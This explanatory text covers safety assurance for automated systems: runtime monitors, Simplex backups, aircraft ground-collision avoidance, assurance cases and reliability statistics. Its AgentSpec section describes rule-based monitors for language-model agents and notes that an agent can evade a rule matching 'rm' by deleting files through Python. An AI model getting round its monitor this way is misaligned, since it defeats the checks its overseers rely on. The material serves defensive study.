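An explanation is a hypothesis, whether it comes from a formula, a saliency map or the system's own words. An engineer can test it by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same and running the system again. In the track tests of the Apollo driving software, for example, late detection of the pedestrian is a plausible cause of the collision. To test this, an engineer could replay the case in the simulator and give the software the pedestrian's true position. If the car still hit the pedestrian, late detection couldn't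 be the whole explanation, and the software's switching between giving way and overtaking would be the next possible cause to test.

When the outcome varies between runs, one safe run after a change is weak evidence that the change prevented the failure. If the original case fails half the time, a rerun will still be safe half the time even if the change has no effect. Five safe runs in a row would then happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

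Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the lane car receives four pushes of 1.5 metres instead of three, removing only the first doesn't prevent a failure, because the other three are enough to cause one. Removing only the last doesn't help either, because the car has already gone over the limit by then. An engineer who tested each separately would conclude that neither matters, but removing both prevents the failure, because the car then never gets beyond 2.25 metres.

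## Checking the system while it runs

A *monitor* is a program that checks whether the run in progress meets the specification. This is easier than a search or a proof, because it covers only one run and nobody has to guess the disturbances in advance. Preventing a violation, rather than just reporting it, requires an earlier alarm and something safe to switch to.

### Building a monitor from a formula

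Engineers usually have a program generate the monitor from the formula. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues explain in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that this avoids some of the mistakes people make when writing monitors by hand. These mistakes matter because the monitor is part of the trusted base.

One method keeps track of what the formula still requires and updates this after every event. Take the household rule "no cookie until the homework is done":

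- If the child finishes the homework, the answer is "satisfied for good".
- If the child eats a cookie first, the answer is "violated".
- If neither happens, the answer is "not yet known" and the requirement stays the same.

The monitor only has to store the part of the requirement that remains to be met, not the whole record. It reports "violated" when every possible continuation of the record would break the formula, and "satisfied for good" when every continuation would satisfy it. Neither result can change later. Some formulas allow only one of these results, and some allow neither.

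| Requirement | Can the answer be "violated"? | Can it be "satisfied for good"? |
|---|---|---|
| The offset never exceeds 2.5 metres | Yes, as soon as it does | No |
| The offset stays within 2.5 metres for three steps | Yes | Yes, after the third step |
| The car eventually reaches its destination | No | Yes, on arrival |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No |
| Every request is answered within five seconds | Yes, after five seconds without an answer | No |

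After a million steps within the limit, the lane car could still exceed it at the next one, so the monitor's answer stays "not yet known". The monitor can never settle the rule about requests without a deadline. However long a request has waited, the system may still answer it, and even if the system has answered every request so far, it may ignore the next one. Bartocci and colleagues conclude that such a property isn't worth monitoring with these three answers.

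Instead of adding a deadline, an engineer can split "not yet known" into "satisfied so far" and "violated so far". If a program stops while a request is still open, the last answer is "violated so far", so the engineer at least knows where to look.

A monitor built only from the formula also accounts for continuations that the system can't produce. Under Assumption A, an invariant shows that the lane car stays within its limit, so a monitor that used the car's equation and the assumption could return "satisfied for good" at the start. That verdict would be wrong if a push exceeded 1 metre.

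Engineers must also decide how closely to connect the monitor to the system. If the system waits for the monitor after every event, it runs more slowly, but the monitor can stop it immediately. If the two run separately, the system may have taken further steps by the time the monitor detects a violation. The extra code that records events can also change the system's timing, which may hide a fault or alter its effects. Recording only some events reduces this problem but leaves gaps in the record.

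### Acting before the car reaches its limit

Under Assumption B, the monitor reports a violation only after the third full push, when the lane car is already over its limit. To prevent this, the car needs a backup controller, for example one that corrects 80 per cent of the offset at each step instead of 50:

x(t+1) = 0.2 x(t) + w(t)

The monitor uses the backup whenever the offset exceeds 2 metres and the original controller otherwise. Two calculations prove that the combination is safe under Assumption B:

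- From an offset of at most 2 metres, the original controller lets the car reach at most 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres.
- From an offset of at most 2.5 metres, the backup brings it to at most 0.2 × 2.5 + 1.5 = 2 metres.

The table shows a run with a full push to the right at every step.

| Step | Offset without the backup | Offset with the backup available | Controller for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
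| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Original |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Backup |
| 3 | 2.625 | 1.95 | Original |
| 4 | 2.8125 | 2.475 | Backup |
| 5 | 2.906 | 1.995 | Original |

A push of 2 metres breaks the guarantee, because it can take the car from an offset of 2 metres to 3 metres before the backup acts. Switching to the backup at an offset of 1 metre instead would make the car safe against pushes of up to 2 metres. But under Assumption C, the backup would then steer in about one step in 30, compared with about one in 4,000 when the threshold is 2 metres. No threshold protects against repeated pushes of more than 2 metres, because the car would eventually exceed its limit even if the backup steered all the time.

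For this to work, the monitor must be able to observe the relevant state, the alarm must come early enough, and the fallback must be safe from wherever the switch happens. Sensor error and switching delay both mean that the monitor has to switch at a smaller offset. If its sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, it has to switch at a measured offset of 1.9 metres. If switching takes one extra step, it has to switch at 1 metre, since the original controller could otherwise take the car from 2 metres to 2.5 and then to 2.75.

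### Simplex and shielding

The lane car with its backup is a small example of the *Simplex architecture*. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a high-performance controller combined with a verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. The high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that obey a safety limit now from states in which the system can continue to obey it. A car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system within the limit.

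For a complicated system, engineers may be unable to calculate all those states in advance. The monitor can instead simulate what would happen if the main controller acted for one more step and the backup then took over. If the backup fails in the simulation, the monitor switches to the backup now.

The threshold of 2 metres in the lane example depends on the original steering rule. A neural network might steer towards the edge of the lane, so the monitor would have to check each command before the car carries it out. At an offset of 2.25 metres, any command that corrects at least 56 per cent of the offset keeps the car within its limit, even if a full push follows. The monitor could let such commands through and raise weaker ones to 56 per cent, which interferes less than switching to the backup, which corrects 80 per cent.

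In reinforcement learning, researchers often call such a mechanism a *shield*, especially when it protects the system during training. The learner can then try actions without causing an accident. Because the shield checks commands regardless of how the controller chose them, engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof every time they retrain the controller. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't hold if the real system differs significantly from its model.

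### Taking over from a pilot

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

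Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It acts at the last moment, and the pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but earlier official counts are consistent with this figure. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later counted 12.

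A count of saves doesn't measure how often the system fails. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the fault took the navigation data offline, disabled Auto GCAS, and made the pilot's main horizon display unreliable while the aircraft was in cloud. The pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet, and the aircraft was destroyed. A single fault had affected both the pilot's instruments and the system meant to correct the pilot's mistakes, so the backup was unavailable when the pilot needed it.

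False alarms can also make a monitor useless. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, examine how to bring the technology to small civilian aircraft and set three goals for it: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots of these aircraft often ignore or switch off warning systems that raise too many false alarms. Certified autopilots generally stay below twice the force of gravity, so they have to start pulling up earlier than a fighter, which can pull up harder. At that point the pilot may still have the situation under control.

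Early flight data suggest that considering several escape routes, instead of one fixed manoeuvre, reduces this problem. The experimental system rarely interfered needlessly in 53 flights, and it avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents. However, the tests uncovered critical deficiencies in the software, and 61.3 flight hours are far too few to measure the rate of rare accidents it would cause.

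### When conditions no longer match the test

A monitor can check both the specification and the assumptions behind a guarantee. In the lane example, it can calculate each push from two successive offsets, since w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.5 x(t) while the original controller is steering. If a push of 1.6 metres takes the car from 0.2 to 1.7 metres, the car is still well within its limit, but Assumption B has failed and the proof no longer applies. The car could then slow down or hand over to a driver before a more dangerous push arrives.

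Checking a probability model takes longer, because no single push can disprove it. Suppose the monitor averages pushes in groups of 25 and raises an alarm if a group's average is above 0.3 metres. Under Assumption C, it raises a false alarm for about 0.13 per cent of groups. If a crosswind increases the average push to 0.5 metres, the monitor misses the change in about 2.3 per cent of groups. Averaging more pushes would reduce both kinds of error but delay the alarm.

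Many conditions, such as whether a road scene looks like those in the training data, have no simple formula. Engineers can train a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but the detector also makes mistakes. In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues tested detectors on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs by showing it images from other collections. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A detector based on the network's confidence missed 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average, and one based on a different combination of the network's output scores missed 33 per cent. Further training with a separate set of unfamiliar images reduced the second figure to about 3 per cent, but the unfamiliar inputs that a deployed system meets may not resemble any of those images.

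A detector that rejects 5 per cent of ordinary images would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average if a camera took ten images a second. Since real changes are rare, most alarms could be false, as with the grader of rare violations. Requiring several unfamiliar images in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real change.

Checking a car's location isn't enough, because a map can confirm that the car is on an approved freeway, but a construction closure changes where it may drive on that freeway. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026.

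Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into work zones and that a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway service in every market, for the second time that year. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

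A car can enter a closure because it fails to recognise the cones and signs, or because it recognises them but has no suitable response. Better detection would solve only the first problem. The second is harder on a freeway than on a quiet street, because stopping in a lane with fast traffic creates a new danger. Waymo's low crash rates are little evidence about either problem, since the human benchmark they are compared with leaves out freeways.

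### Enforcing rules on software agents

Software agents built on language models can run code, send messages and control machines. A monitor can check each action against a set of rules before the agent carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing these rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, before the agent transfers money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

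Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand from descriptions of the risks. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. In 58 of the other 89 cases, the agent's code didn't contain the fault the request had asked for. Leaving these out raises the share to 91 per cent, in line with the paper's headline figure of over 90 per cent. Of the 31 cases the rules missed, 22 involved code that could leak secrets indirectly, for example through its timing. After reviewing the 333 flagged programs, the researchers judged 58 harmless and let them run.

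The tasks for an agent that controls a robot arm covered ten kinds of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules. In eight driving scenarios, a car running the Apollo software had previously broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. The rules prevented the problem every time.

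The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical task took the code agent 25.4 seconds and the robot agent 9.8 seconds. Asking a user or a language model takes much longer than these checks, so a rule that often requires this can still slow the agent down.

OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote less reliable rules. They caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented the problem in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, which would mean the rules missed about 29 per cent of the hazardous tasks. They also say the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of these tasks, which contradicts the recall figure. Some rules were too narrow and covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Stronger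 models would probably do better now, but someone still has to check the rules for both kinds of mistake.

A rule can act only on what the monitor can observe. If a rule looks for the command "rm", which deletes files, an agent can delete the same files with a Python function that doesn't contain "rm". Checking what the program does to the files, rather than its code, would close this gap. The monitor can also prevent an action only if it checks it beforehand. Refusing to send an email is usually a safe fallback, but once the agent has sent it, the monitor can only report the mistake.

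## Combining several results into a decision

The decision to release a system usually rests on several results, each with its own assumptions. Engineers use an *assurance case* to show how these results fit together. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its three parts. *Claims* state properties of the system or its surroundings. *Evidence* is the observations, measurements and experiments that support some of the claims. The *argument* leads from the evidence through smaller claims to the main one. A useful case also lists the remaining doubts, because whoever approves the system has to decide whether they are acceptable.

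### How results support each other

Suppose the main claim is that the lane car will never be more than 2.5 metres to the right of centre on a particular road. A proof, a series of test drives and a monitor could together support this claim.

| Result | What it establishes | Assumption | What supports the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The offset never exceeds 2 metres | No push exceeds 1 metre | The test drives and the monitor |
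| Test drives | None of 3 million pushes exceeded 1 metre, so at most about one in a million does (95 per cent confidence) | The weather stays as it was during the tests | The monitor, which measures every push |
| Monitor | After any push of more than 1 metre, the backup controller takes over | The car is still within its limit at that moment | The proof: from 2 metres, a push of up to 1.5 metres takes the car no further than 2.5 |

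A push could still exceed 1.5 metres, or the monitor's sensor could fail. Gusts also come in clusters, so 3 million pushes may provide less evidence than 3 million independent ones would.

If the specification is wrong, none of the three results shows that the car is safe. Suppose a crash barrier stands closer to the lane than the engineers thought, and the limit should have been 1.8 metres. Four full pushes of 1 metre take the car to 1.875 metres. The proof is still correct, the test drives record no violation, and the monitor raises no alarm.

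*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a real case of this kind. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one that it rated healthier. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken rule for judging a computer healthy therefore disabled both the control and the warning. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

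### Whether layers of checking multiply

Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are difficult, and that each program fails on a tenth of these, chosen independently, and on no others. Each program still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as one in a million, even though neither program influences the other.

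Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether real programs behave this way. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of these tests.

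If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

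Supporters of combining separately written programs criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that a combination may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that combining programs is useless.

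Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

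Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### A simple backup that is probably perfect

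Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is allowed. The system has two channels, A and B, either of which can make it safe. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, for example, a software system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. Channel A is complicated, so engineers test it and estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail.

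The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that the system fails when called upon is then at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Difficult cases don't undermine this calculation as they did with two fallible programs. B either has a fault or doesn't, whichever case comes next, so a failure of A in a particular case says nothing about whether B is perfect.

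The calculation has several conditions:

- Each channel can make the system safe without the other, and they share almost no equipment.
- B is perfect in the sense that matters for safety. A proof supports this but doesn't guarantee it, because the proved specification may be wrong.
- The figure for A comes from tests that match real use and detect failures correctly.
- Doubts about A and B have no common cause, such as a mistake in the requirements for both.

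The last condition rarely holds completely. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that something shared causes both channels to fail, and suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value. The total is then about 0.00002. Improving the channels further can't bring the total below C. If both figures fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001.

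A decision-maker should also know that the product averages two possibilities. Leaving C aside, there is a 99 per cent chance that B is perfect and the system never fails from a design fault, and a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect and the system may fail as often as once in 1,000 cases. If thousands of identical systems are in use, either all of them have the fault or none does.

A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. Each extra channel that can shut down a reactor might do so unnecessarily, which Littlewood and Rushby count as a separate risk.

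### Prior confidence and a record without failures

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't assure a critical system. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one in two. So no feasible test can show that an airliner meets its limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

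Engineers nevertheless certify airliners, because they know more than the test results. They have examined the design, and perhaps proved parts of it correct, so they have some confidence that it contains no dangerous fault. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this confidence with the test record. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail, so the conservative version uses only a few numbers and assumes the worst about the rest of the prior distribution.

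Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, work out the case where the only such number is P, the prior probability that the software has no faults. Suppose that faulty software would fail with probability q each time the system has to act. After n uses without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

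The method uses the worst value of q, which is neither very large nor very small. A large q would almost certainly have led the tests to expose the fault, while a fault with a tiny q would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next m uses. With P = 90 per cent, 1,000 successful tests and 100 future uses, the worst q is just under one in 1,000, and the chance of no failure in those future uses is at least 99.6 per cent.

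For long test records, the formula gives these minimum chances of no failure:

| Prior confidence in no faults | Future use a tenth as long as the tests | As long as the tests | Ten times as long | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95% |

Testing adds most to predictions about the near future, while predictions about the distant future depend almost entirely on prior confidence. The bottom row shows Bloomfield and Rushby's example, in which, with 95 per cent prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely.

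Bloomfield and Rushby use this to justify releasing a system in stages. If a small fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and each year's flights then provide evidence for flying more hours the next year. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a greater risk, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start.

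The method is only as reliable as the prior confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Software assessors rarely get such feedback, because even a product that has run for years without trouble may contain an undiscovered fault. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* how an assessor can instead include doubts about independence in the calculation.

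### Systems that learn

Prior confidence comes from understanding how a system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for most machine-learning components. They also regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. They advise trusting the learned parts as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems, as in the Simplex architecture. The learned part then corresponds to channel A and the guard to channel B.

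This works well if the guard can observe everything it needs without machine learning. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever the drone's neural network does. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and if it gets their positions from the same neural network as the main controller, both will miss the same people. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers. A second perception system, built differently, catches some of the first one's mistakes, and a simple emergency brake backs up both. The assurance comes from the brake, and the two perception systems only have to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the two systems failing independently, which nobody can show.

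The brake covers only some hazards, however. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that forward collisions aren't the only hazard and that sudden braking is an unattractive remedy. Hazards are even harder to cover for general-purpose language models, because a list of them would have to account for everything people might use the models for. A system that only gives medical advice has a shorter list, and its designers can block requests about anything else.

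### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Whoever writes an assurance case usually works for the organisation that wants to release the system, and starts from the claim that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 1986 experiment, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. She prefers an analysis that starts by asking how the system could cause harm.

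A British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed key dangers. According to the review, the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, so preparing the case became a paperwork exercise.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance cases to undergo "dialectical examination", in which people argue against the case as well as for it. This helps only if the critics are independent and can delay the release. Without a written case, the same bias could go unnoticed because critics would have no stated argument to attack. The Nimrod case is therefore a better reason to pay someone to refute assurance cases than to stop writing them.

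### What an update does to old evidence

An update can invalidate only some of the evidence. If engineers change the lane car's steering rule to correct 60 per cent of the offset instead of 50, the wind measurements remain valid, because the pushes don't depend on the steering. The proof needs a new line of arithmetic. The monitor also needs a change, which is easy to forget. It calculates each push as x(t+1) − 0.5 x(t), and the 0.5 should now be 0.4. With the old formula, a push of 1.1 metres at an offset of 1.5 metres appears to be only 0.95 metres, so the monitor misses the violation of Assumption A.

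The record of past operation is harder to judge. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that under the standard IEC 61508 such a record counts only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The assessor can instead explicitly claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, and state how much confidence that claim deserves.

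If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent. The same limit therefore holds for the new version with at least 85 per cent confidence. The assessor has to take the old version's record into account when setting the 90 per cent figure, because a very reliable version is harder to match.

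How much confidence to place in the claim that a new version is no worse than the old one depends on the change. Where stopping is safe, adding an independent safety monitor that can only stop the system will almost never create new dangerous failures. Correcting a known fault usually helps, but sometimes introduces another. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so the claim then needs new tests, including tests of the cases that the old version handled well.

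Evidence collection also has to continue after release. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking lesser claims during operation, such as the claim that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians. Frequent violations would show that part of the case is wrong, possibly before anyone is hurt. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, adds that some near misses involve no such violation. A car may record a safe distance only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. To count this as a near miss, the system has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.
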